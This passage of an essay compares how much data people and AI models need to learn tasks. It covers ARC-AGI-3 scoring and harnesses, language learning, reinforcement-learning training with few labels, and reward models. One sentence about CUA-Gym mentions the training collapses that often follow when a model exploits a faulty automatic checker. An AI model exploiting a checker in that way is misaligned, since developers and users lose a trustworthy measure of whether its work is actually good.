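Between 50 and 5,000 examples, $c$ is about 0.44, so each doubling of the number of examples adds about 0.3 to the log odds. The next example adds roughly $c/n$, which is 0.009 after 50 examples and 0.0004 after 1,000. A model's "gain per example" therefore means little without the number of examples already used.

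A safer comparison is how much practice each learner needs to make the same improvement. A student needs about seven attempts to go from 67% to 80%, at 0.1 log odds per attempt. By interpolation, the model needs about 260 more examples to do the same, going from 50 to about 310, which is nearly 40 times as many. For the topic students learned fastest in the MATHia study, the ratio is about 180.

The ratio is very different for the music pupils. They took about 28 attempts to improve from 67% to 72.7%, and the model needs about 75 additional examples to make the same gain, less than three times as many. The ratio depends at least as much on the human skill chosen as on the model.

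A fair comparison needs several adjustments before anyone draws the plot. Students start with a lesson, so the model should get the same explanation in its prompt, and its score with no examples should include that help. Both learners should answer new cases without hints. Guessing matters too, because a score of 65% means less on a yes-or-no question than on an open one. If guessing succeeds with probability $g$, a simple correction is

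$$p' = \frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

Correcting for guessing turns a score of 65% into 30% on a yes-or-no question and 53% on a question with four options. Most of the students' questions were open-ended, while most of Je and Raffel's tasks asked the model to choose an answer. Researchers should also convert each task's curve separately before averaging, because averaging fast and slow tasks distorts the curve in the same way as averaging fast and slow people.

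Even after these corrections, one attempt is not equivalent to one labelled example. A student who makes a mistake may get a hint, an explanation and a worked solution, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on short answers gives a model only the answer. Specialists designed the feedback for these particular skills, so it also counts as expert labels in the forecast's sense, although one set serves thousands of students. The human curves therefore don't show people learning without labels.

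The unit of practice differs as well. A student's attempt may be one step of a subtraction problem, while a model's example can be a question about a whole passage. The model may go through its examples hundreds of times within hours. Students practise over hours or weeks and forget some of what they learned between sessions. Experiments that give people and models the same task can remove the difference in units, but not the difference in what they already knew.

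## People and models learning the same task

People learn new games quickly largely because of knowledge they bring from outside the game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps by disguising a simple platform game. Players had to get a figure past hazards and up ladders to a goal, and nobody told them the aim. With ordinary graphics, they finished in under 2 minutes on average. The researchers then kept the rules but changed the pictures, for example by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks or making ladders look different from one another. With all of these cues masked, people took over 20 minutes.

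A reinforcement-learning agent that started from random weights had no such knowledge. In a smaller comparison, people needed about 3,000 actions to finish a game with recognisable pictures and over 6,000 with unfamiliar textures, while the agent needed about four million in both cases. With recognisable pictures, the agent therefore needed more than a thousand times as many actions as people did. Familiar pictures explain a factor of two of the gap in that game, and perhaps a factor of ten in the fully disguised one.

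The rest of the gap isn't necessarily due to a better algorithm, because the players still knew that keys move things and that games can be won, and disguising the game couldn't remove that knowledge. Prior knowledge could therefore still explain the gap, but most of it would have to be of this more abstract kind.

Agents that learn from scratch have improved a lot since then. In *EfficientZero V2* (2024), Wang, Liu and colleagues gave an agent the two hours of play per game that Atari 100k allows. The agent learns a model of each game and uses it to search ahead before each move. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester with about two hours of practice, its median score was 129%. Its mean was higher, at 243%, because it did extremely well on a few games.

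The system still does badly on other games. In Private Eye, a detective game where a player can search for a long time without reward, it scored about 100 points, while the human tester scored nearly 70,000. In Seaquest it scored about 2,000, compared with the tester's 42,000. Two hours can be enough for a machine to learn a game when rewards come often, but it learns almost nothing when they don't. A person who recognises a detective game has some idea what to look for before earning any reward.

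### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 gives unfamiliar games to pretrained models, which start with a great deal of general knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, describes the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test has 135 small games, 25 of them public. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nothing happens until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules or how to win.

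The games' designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". Players can use only basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

ARC-AGI-3 is a fairly direct test of data efficiency because its score depends on how many actions a player takes to finish each level the first time. Thinking doesn't count as an action, and a model can reason between moves for as long as its budget allows. The score therefore measures how much experience the model needs, regardless of how much computing it uses.

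To set the human baseline, the foundation paid members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people had one attempt at each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

People solved 100% of the games as a group, but most individual attempts failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All 10 people who tried one game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

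### How squaring and capping shape the score

For each level, let $h$ be the human baseline and $a$ the number of actions the model took. The baseline was originally the second-best player's count, but one lucky guess could set it too low, so the foundation switched to the median among players who completed the level. The level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

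The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow a score of 132%, but the explanation beside it gives 115% as the maximum.

| Model's actions | Ratio of human to model actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 115% (400% without the cap) |
| 20 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25 | 0.80 | 64% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 4% |
| More than 100 | – | 0%, because the test stops the model |

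A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit. A score of 25% could therefore mean that the model finished every level but took twice as many actions as the baseline, or that it finished a few levels efficiently and got stuck on the rest.

Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1 to 5 out of a total of 15. A model that matches people on the first four levels and takes twice as many actions on the last one scores

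$$\frac{1+2+3+4+5\times 0.25}{15} = 75\%$$

A second cap limits a model's score to the weighted share of levels it has completed. A model that easily beats people on the first three levels but never finishes the fourth gets 40%, instead of the 46% its level scores would give it.

Under these caps, a model that earns 115% on the first four levels can use about 19% more actions than the baseline on the last and still score 100% for the game. So ARC Prize isn't quite right to describe a score of 100% as matching or beating the baseline on every level.

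The rule that stops a model after five times the baseline matters more. The foundation considers its effect negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4% anyway. But a model that can't finish a level can't go on to the next one, so the rule can greatly lower the score of a model that starts slowly and does well later. If a model would have taken six times the baseline on level two and then matched people on the last three, it would score 87% without the limit but only 7% with it, assuming that stopping ends the game.

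When the foundation released the test in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, and the best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. The models left nearly all of the levels unfinished. Slow play alone can't explain scores this low, since a model that completed every level with five times as many actions as a human would have scored 4%. A model would score 0.50% if it played 55 five-level games and completed only the tutorial level, at human pace, in about four of them.

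### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Models improved very quickly after that. Some of the improvement came from changing the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

Under the Standard harness, a model can keep the notes it writes, but it loses its private reasoning after every action. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh on every turn. The harness also drops the oldest messages once the history passes 175,000 characters. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise long histories, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

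ARC Prize now also tests models with a Provider Adapter, which turns on such features. The scores below are for the semi-private set, 55 games that the foundation keeps secret but has to send to the companies' servers during testing.

| Model | Result reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
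| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard scores for the newest models come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, which was presumably the adapter.

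The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including its own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness alone, the best score still rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November.

The adapter is the fairer condition for comparing models with people, because a person playing the game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. The Standard harness is more like making a player leave the room after every move and come back with only a written note. It's a reasonable test of note-taking, but a weaker measure of how much experience a model needs.

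Astra's notes give some idea of how it learns so quickly. It wrote down each game's rules and positions in its own shorthand, then used them to plan sequences of moves. In another set-up, where it could also write and run programs, it built a route-finder for a maze game, added combat rules when guards appeared, and checked its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize reports results from that set-up separately.

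### Who is missing from the comparison

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games.

The plot behind these figures shows only levels that Astra completed. This kind of selection can be very misleading, because a model that finished one level in ten, all of them easy, could beat the human baseline on every level in its plot. It can't matter much for Astra's run, because the second cap prevents a model's overall score from exceeding the weighted share of levels it finished, and Astra scored 98.6% at that setting on the semi-private games. A similar plot for its Standard run could omit many more levels.

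The human baseline also counts only the people who finished, which makes it harder to beat. If ten people try a level, five might finish in 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 actions, while the other five give up after 100. The baseline would be 40, the median of those who finished, but a typical person in the group would need more than 60 actions or never finish. On late levels that few people reached, Astra was therefore compared with the better players.

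A different bias probably favours Astra. The testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved game, with no reward for using fewer actions, so it made sense to press keys quickly and see what happened. Astra could think at length before each move. Its high-effort run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, compared with about $13 per attempted game for people, before bonuses. If testers had lost money for every action, they might have thought longer and moved less. The result is good evidence that Astra needs very little experience to learn these games, but weaker evidence that people need more.

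No one outside the companies knows how much the models had practised on similar games. The foundation believes that recent models had seen a great deal of material resembling its earlier puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. A developer could also generate thousands of imitations of the public ARC-AGI-3 games to train on. The foundation tried to limit the benefit of such training by making the private games different from the public ones.

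Such practice wouldn't make the action counts wrong, because Astra did learn each new game in that few moves. But the counts would then show only that a model can learn a new game quickly after practising on many others, much as an experienced player can, and not that it would be equally quick at an unfamiliar kind of task.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that is built on an open model and runs on one graphics card without internet access. It tries a short batch of actions to test a guess about a game's rules, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. Its weights do not change in response to the test games. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's competition, which uses a separate set of games from the semi-private ones. One of the selected versions had used reinforcement learning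 beforehand, so the agent may have started with some practice, but everything it learned about a particular game came from that game.

In the forecast's terms, the player learns the new task without expert labels. This works because the game gives feedback. The next frame shows when a guess about what a key does was wrong, and the player moves to a new level after solving the current one.

### Learning a language from a child's share of words

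The games compare adults with models that have read far more than any adult. Researchers who study language learning have instead limited a model's training data to roughly the language a child receives.

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings included about 37,500 utterances. The network had to learn which words went with which scenes, and then pick which of four pictures matched a word. It was right 61.6% of the time on 22 common words, compared with 25% for guessing.

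The 61 hours are about 1% of the time the child was awake, so the network had less experience than the child. It also learned much less, since it could match the word "ball" to a ball but couldn't ask for one. The experiment shows that a general learning method can pick up some word meanings from very little data. A fuller comparison would need recordings of nearly everything a child hears and tests of the same abilities in the child and the network.

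In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, entrants train language models on at most 100 million words of text, about as many words as a child might encounter by early adolescence. In the first contest, the best entries did better on its tests than some models trained on trillions of words, though no entry could converse or reason like a 12-year-old. Much of the scoring depended on grammar, such as recognising which of two sentences is acceptable, and models seem able to learn grammar from relatively little text.

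### Rules and memories

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (2025), Lerousseau and Summerfield gave 530 people and a set of small Transformers the same learning task. Each trial showed a sequence of items followed by a query. A learner could answer either by working out the rule from the sequence, which also works for new items, or by remembering the answer from earlier trials.

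The researchers varied how often examples repeated. Both people and networks tended to memorise examples they saw many times, and to learn the rule when the examples were diverse. A balanced mixture let them do both. The order mattered only to people, who benefited when the diverse examples came early.

People and networks responded to the mixture of examples in similar ways, but they didn't necessarily need the same number. The networks started from random weights, while the people were adults who had been finding patterns all their lives. The mixture matters to a developer deciding which examples to buy, because two hundred filings that all follow the same template might teach a model that template, while a smaller, more varied set might teach it the court's rules.

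People learn categories that follow a simple rule better when related examples are grouped together, and they learn categories without a simple rule better when the examples are mixed. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) found both patterns in neural networks. Grouping helped when a network learned from examples in its context, and mixing helped when it learned by changing its weights. This suggests that learning from a prompt is closer to how people apply a rule they have just worked out, and that fine-tuning is closer to slow practice.

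Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, taught language models invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The models usually drew more conclusions from the facts when they were in the prompt. For instance, a model fine-tuned on "A is the mother of B" may fail to name B's mother, although it can do so easily when the sentence is in the prompt. Performance after fine-tuning improved when the researchers had a model spell out such conclusions and added them to the training data. They tested no people, but most adults would infer who B's mother is from that single sentence.

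Fine-tuning curves such as Je and Raffel's may overstate how much material a model needs, at least when the material fits in a prompt and the task is to reason from it.

### A language from one grammar book

In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested models on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in the Indonesian part of New Guinea. Almost none of it appears on the internet. The researchers gave the models a linguist's grammar of the language, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then asked them to translate new ones. One of the researchers learned from the same materials to provide a human baseline.

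They scored translations with chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short runs of letters a translation shares with the correct one.

| Direction | Best model in 2023 | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

The models of 2023 couldn't process the whole book at once. A year later Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could, and Google reported that it translated into Kalamang about as well as the person who had learned from the same materials. It was still behind that person when translating from Kalamang. Frontier models have improved a lot since then, so the 2023 gap is now mostly of historical interest.

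The human baseline was only one person, who was not a professional translator. That person already knew English and some linguistics, and the models had been trained on text about thousands of languages. But both received the same new information, and neither could have learned much Kalamang anywhere else.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) later examined which part of the materials the models were using. Nearly all of the improvement came from the book's translated example sentences, and its explanations of grammar added almost nothing. For the models they tested, a few hundred good examples helped more than several hundred pages of rules. If that also held for legal work, a court's old filings would help a model more than the court's rulebook. Newer models are much better at following long instructions,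 so they may benefit more from written rules.

### Which results apply to professional skills

Of these experiments, the Kalamang test is most like learning a court's formatting rules. In both, the learner already knows a great deal, reads a written description, studies some examples and then handles new cases. A linguist produced the grammar and the sentences to document the language, so they aren't expert labels in the forecast's sense.

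ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to a different part of office work, learning unfamiliar software. A paralegal using a new filing system can click a button, see what happens and undo it. A model that learns an unexplained game in fewer actions than most people should be able to learn a program like that too, without anyone building a practice version first. This result seems to weaken Patel's example of the labs buying environments for Excel. But the skill isn't guaranteed to transfer. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, while real software can fail unpredictably or depend on what other people do.

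Neither test covers unwritten preferences. An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player when a level is complete, but a court's filing system will accept a motion even if its long footnotes irritate the judge. Unless the model could infer that preference from the judge's old rulings, someone would have to correct it, as software corrected Koedinger's students.

The Atari results apply mainly to games and to machines that practise in simulators, because no developer would start from random weights to teach a model law. The child-scale results are relevant to Patel's lifetime count and to the dispute between Byrnes and Knoche about the brain's algorithm, but hardly to the amount of data a model needs to learn a new skill.

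A closer test would use real professional work. Researchers could choose a court whose rules and filings neither the models nor a group of new paralegals had seen, give both the same documents, and have one supervisor correct their drafts in the same way. They would then compare how many corrections each needed before the supervisor would sign the filing.

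## What experts supply in reinforcement learning and what could replace it

In reinforcement learning, an expert writes a task and a way of scoring attempts at it. A program then scores as many attempts as the developer can afford to run, whereas a supervisor who corrects drafts has to read every one.

### One training step

Suppose a lawyer gives a model the text of a motion and the court's rules, and writes a checklist of ten formatting requirements that a program can apply. The model writes eight versions of the filing, which meet 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 9 of the requirements. GRPO, the algorithm that compares attempts at the same problem, converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage:

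$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the best attempt has an advantage of 2.1 and the worst has −1.4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. It usually gives no extra credit for changing a token's probability by more than about 20% in one update, which limits how much a single lucky attempt can change the model. The slightly altered model then tries the next filing.

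If the lawyer had given credit only for meeting all ten requirements, every attempt would have scored 0 and the model would have learned nothing. A detailed checklist is therefore most useful when the task is still too hard for the model.

The court-filing example uses 200 expert labels, each a checklist, and 100,000 rollouts. Suppose, again for illustration, that each checklist takes an expert an hour at $100 an hour, and that a million tokens of output cost $1. The labels then cost $20,000. The rollouts cost $1,000 if each is 10,000 tokens long, but $100,000 if each is a million tokens long.

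Developers can get more out of each label by letting the model make more attempts at each problem. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter model between 4 and 32 attempts at each mathematics problem. For a given number of problems, the model made the fewest errors with 32 attempts. *CoScale-RL* (2026) collects more worked solutions only for problems the model can't yet solve, and gives the model more attempts at those it can.

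When attempts are the main expense, a developer can add a critic, a second network that estimates how well an attempt is going. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a critic, in more than 1,200 training runs. On long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO did better with 128 attempts per update, but GRPO matched it with 2,048. A critic can therefore reduce the number of attempts needed, but the lawyer still has to write the checklists.

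### At most one bit per attempt

Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by Toby Ord, compares how much information a model receives in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so that is the most a model can learn from each token of text. A model that already knows how common each token is can learn about 11 bits per token, and one that is well into pretraining can learn about 3.

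In 2025, a model's attempt at a hard reasoning problem took more than 10,000 tokens, and a pass-or-fail score at the end gives at most one bit of information. That is less than 0.0001 bits per token, over 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For a task that takes a million tokens, it is at least 3 million times less.

Even one bit is the best case. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in a result is

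$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail result carries, on average, 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, 0.08 bits at 1% and 0.00002 bits at one in a million. Pass-or-fail results for all 100,000 court filings would contain at most 100,000 bits, about as much as 33,000 tokens of ordinary text. Scores out of ten could carry up to 3.5 bits each, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from partial credit.

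He also accepts that some bits are worth more than others, since the exact wording of a hasty online comment is hardly worth learning. His best guess is that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they practise but does little to broaden what else they can do. When DeepMind trained a system on one Atari game, the system usually became worse at learning another.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) replies that the few bits in reinforcement learning are all about success at the task, while most of the bits in text are about something else. It notes that language models can improve a lot in as few as ten training steps. Developers can also train a model to imitate its own successful attempts, which gives it feedback on every token. This works less well than reinforcement learning, though it should work far better if the number of bits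 were what mattered. Most tokens in a successful attempt had little to do with the success, so when the model imitates all of them, only a small share of the feedback is useful.

The essay is speculative by its own description and has no measurements, but its comparison is a good reason not to judge a method by bits alone. The essay's view, like Ord's, is that a few bits can't teach a model something far from what it already knows. Developers therefore often add "mid-training" on material that resembles the target task, so that some attempts succeed once reinforcement learning starts. Experts may have to supply that material.

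Ord's argument in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* is mainly about the cost of computing. He estimates that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more compute when it answers. A lawyer spends the same time on a checklist however much compute the model uses, because the model's attempts don't take up the lawyer's time.

### From thousands of problems to one

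Wang and colleagues trained a mathematics model on a single problem, which is the most extreme example of saving labels. They repeated the experiment with other models, and some benefited more than others. These are average scores, in per cent, on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | 1 problem | 4 problems | 16 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
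| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | – | 19.8 |

Training on one problem gave the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model 87% of the improvement it got from training on 1,209. The other three models got 59–65% of theirs. Sixteen problems produced nearly the full improvement in every model tested with that many.

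Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, tested whether the effect extends to other subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on one basic algebra problem, and its average score across mathematics, the sciences, engineering and other fields rose from 6.4% to 29.2%. Training on a selected set of more than a thousand mathematics problems gave 25.0%, and a larger standard set gave 19.5%.

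Other tasks need more variety. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained models to operate computer software with three sizes of training set. Results improved with each larger set and showed no sign of levelling off at 12,000 tasks. *Ambient @ EgoLongQA 2026* (2026) describes a small model that answers questions about long videos. Reinforcement learning produced no repeatable improvement on new cases. The model's developers suspect they had too few suitable videos, because only about 25 were both similar to the test and new to the model.

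### Learning or release

Further tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that their training mainly brought out an ability the model already had. When they rewarded the smaller mathematics model just for giving an answer in the expected format, right or wrong, its score on MATH500 rose from 36% to 65%. This increase was about four-fifths as large as the one from rewarding correct answers.

They also tried false answers to the wind-speed problem. With the official answer, 12.8, the model reached 74.8%. With 929,725, which the model never produced, it reached 64.4%, because the training also encouraged varied outputs. With 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, it reached 57.0%. A wrong label can therefore be worse if the model sometimes matches it than if it never does.

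Putting the problem in the prompt as an example raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 51.0% to 75.4% on the same test, close to the 79.2% it reached after training. Li and colleagues also put their algebra problem in the prompt and got an average of 19.4%. Their untrained model had scored only 5.1% in biology, less than guessing would score on most multiple-choice tests, so it was probably giving many answers in the wrong format.

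But format doesn't explain all of the improvement from training. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems and sorted its mistakes on MATH500. Answers with sound reasoning in the wrong format were rare even before training, at 1.8%. Training reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% to about 20%.

They also gave the model up to 32 attempts at each competition problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If training only made the model more likely to give answers it could already find, the untrained model should catch up as the number of attempts grows. It still solved fewer problems with 32 attempts, although it might have caught up if given thousands.

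So training on a few problems probably both teaches the model new skills and releases hidden ones, but with such small models and familiar mathematics, release accounts for most of the gain. That gain is still useful to a developer, who doesn't care whether the skill is new.

### How model size affects the data needed

Tan and colleagues fitted a formula for reinforcement learning, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and more than 50,000 mathematics problems:

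$$\ln L = -k(N)\ln D + E(N), \qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

Here $L$ is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, $D$ is the amount of training data and $N$ is the number of parameters. $E(N)$ sets the starting level for each model size. The exponent $k$ measures how quickly errors fall with more data. It rises with model size towards a limit, $K_{\max}$, and reaches half that limit at $N_0$ parameters. Fitting the formula to base models with up to 32 billion parameters gave $K_{\max}=0.163$ and $N_0=17$ billion, and the formula then predicted the 72-billion-parameter model well.

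| Parameters | $k$ | Fall in errors from 10 times the data | Data needed to cut errors by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.048 | 10% | 9.2 times as much |
| 32 billion | 0.106 | 22% | 2.7 times |
| 72 billion | 0.132 | 26% | 2.2 times |
| Unlimited | 0.163 | 31% | 1.9 times |

The formula supports Knoche's view that larger models learn from less data, but most of the benefit comes before models reach 72 billion parameters. Even a model of unlimited size would need 70 times as much data to halve its errors. For Llama models, $K_{\max}$ was only about 0.09, so the limit depends on the model family. The researchers warn that the constants depend on the test. They also sorted the training problems from easy to hard, which may have affected the slopes.

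Training on more data doesn't necessarily require more labels, because problems can be reused. When Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed, using each problem 25 times did no significant harm, but using each 100 times led to overfitting. If that holds more widely, 70 times as much data might need only about three times as many distinct problems.

### What each substitute still needs from a person

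The most direct test of learning without labels is to give a model documents and nothing else. Li, Battle and Khattab define this problem in *Machine Studying*. An AI agent gets a collection of documents, prepares without knowing what tasks will come, and then has to make fewer mistakes or answer faster. In their first version, agents have to teach themselves a large software library from its internal code. An agent may change its weights, its notes or the software around it. *Studying Without a Syllabus* (2026) includes a method that organises documents into a tree of skills and indexes, which the model later uses to find the ones it needs.

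Nobody has to write training labels for this, so if it works, the forecast would come true for skills that documents fully describe. A software library is a good case because its code determines what it does, and an agent can run a program to see whether it works. A model would learn about margins and captions from a court's rules and old filings, but it would learn only as much about the judge's tastes as those documents reveal.

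A model can also write its own tasks and scoring. Li, Huang and colleagues had several strong models write problems combining biology, chemistry and physics, and accepted an answer when the models agreed on it. Training on one of these problems, about how many photons of violet light it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA, worked better than training on any single existing problem. The accepted answer is 2, but by the problem's own figures two photons supply only 598.5 of the 600 kilojoules per mole needed, so the answer should be 3.

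That error did little harm because, as with the wind-speed problem, the model was learning almost nothing from the label. It would matter more if a model misread a court rule while writing a checklist, because the model being trained would then practise the mistake on every attempt. The tasks in CUA-Gym also have automatically generated checkers, and performance improved steadily during training on them, without the collapses that often follow when a model exploits a faulty checker. A lawyer might therefore only need to check a sample of model-written checklists. If the developer uses the lawyer's corrections to fix the checklists and then trains on them, those corrections are still expert labels, but there may be very few.

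In self-distillation, a model produces answers with extra help, such as the court's rules in its prompt, and then trains to give the same answers without that help. MIT News' *Teaching large language models to absorb new knowledge* describes a related system, SEAL, which writes training data that restates a passage and draws out its implications, then uses that data to update its own weights. Both methods can make knowledge from a document permanent without an expert writing anything. But the model can't teach itself what the document leaves out. If it trains only on its successful attempts, something also has to decide which ones succeeded.

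Learned simulators need examples of what happens after each action. Dreamer 4 got these from 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft. A simulated judge would need many filings paired with the judge's reactions, but most judges don't record their minor reactions. A simulator trained only on published rulings might predict rejected motions well but be useless on matters of taste, such as whether a footnote would annoy the judge. Training a model on millions of imagined filings would only teach it to get good reactions from the simulator, even where those differ from the judge's.

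Recordings of ordinary work show how people handle cases that nobody thought to document, and mid-training a model on them could make some of its attempts succeed. But recordings still count as expert labels. They may also leave out the reasons for what people do. A recording may show a paralegal shortening a footnote, but not whether the reason was a court rule, the judge's temper or a lack of space. Asking the paralegal to explain would help but take up the time that recording was meant to save.

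### Skills without a cheap checker

All of these methods work best when a program can tell a good attempt from a bad one. If a lawyer instead had to spend ten minutes judging each of the 100,000 filings, the work would take about 16,700 hours, or eight years full-time, and cost $1.7 million at $100 an hour.

The usual replacement is a reward model, a network trained to predict which answer people would prefer, using choices people have made between answers. Building one takes a large set of human judgements, but it can then score any number of attempts. Yin and colleagues compared training with a reward model to training on mathematics that a program can check. They trained each version of their 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts. The last two columns show scores for open-ended conversation, judged by another language model.

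| Training prompts and scoring | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half conversation, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

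Training on checkable mathematics produced 45% of the gain that training on conversation did on AlpacaEval, and 71% on Arena-Hard. Some of this may come from a raw pretrained model learning to answer questions properly. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects didn't close the gap, scoring 30.3 on AlpacaEval. By contrast, training on conversation improved mathematics and code about as much as training on mathematics did.

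Tan and colleagues found less transfer. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, their models hardly improved at code or science, and some of the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. The two studies used different models and training data, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. Both give reason to doubt that practising mathematics will teach a model to do good work in fields where answers can't be checked automatically.

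Reward models are more promising for the forecast. Yin and colleagues needed many human preferences for theirs, but the forecast allows labels for other tasks. If a general reward model could recognise good work in a new field, no expert would need to label anything there. Conversation is an easy case, though, because most people can say which of two chatbot answers they prefer. Someone choosing between two legal briefs might prefer the more fluent one, even if it relies on an argument that the judge in the case always rejects.

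A lawyer who knows the judge could compare pairs of drafts to adapt the reward model, but those comparisons would be expert labels. Psychotherapy is harder still, because a therapist can read two transcripts and say which session seemed better, but it may take months to learn whether that session helped the patient. By then it is hard to tell which of the therapist's remarks made the difference.

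## Testing the forecast against the record and the fitted trends

People have predicted before that machines will stop needing human labels, and at least one such prediction came with a rule for scoring it. In *The AI Bookie*, a betting column in *AI Magazine*, Schaekermann, Homan and colleagues (2020) set out a bet on whether a smaller percentage of machine-learning papers would use human-labelled data in 2025 than in 2020.

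### The bet of 2020

Mike Schaekermann and Christopher Homan bet that the percentage would fall. They expected sensors and long-term records to replace many human judgements. Researchers often use a doctor's reading of a scan in place of the patient's eventual outcome, but doctors disagree with one another, so a record of the outcome itself is better. Schaekermann and Homan also thought that people who enjoy the mathematics of learning algorithms mostly dislike the messy work of collecting annotations and would avoid it. Human judgement is also little help on many useful problems, such as forecasting the weather.

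Lora Aroyo and Praveen Paritosh disagreed, pointing out that search engines already collected huge numbers of clicks and queries yet still needed an increasing number of deliberate human judgements. They expected growing demand for systems that recognise subjective things such as toxic comments, where the disagreement between raters is part of what a model has to learn. They also thought people would have to label data to find the biases in material nobody had checked, such as records of past hiring decisions.

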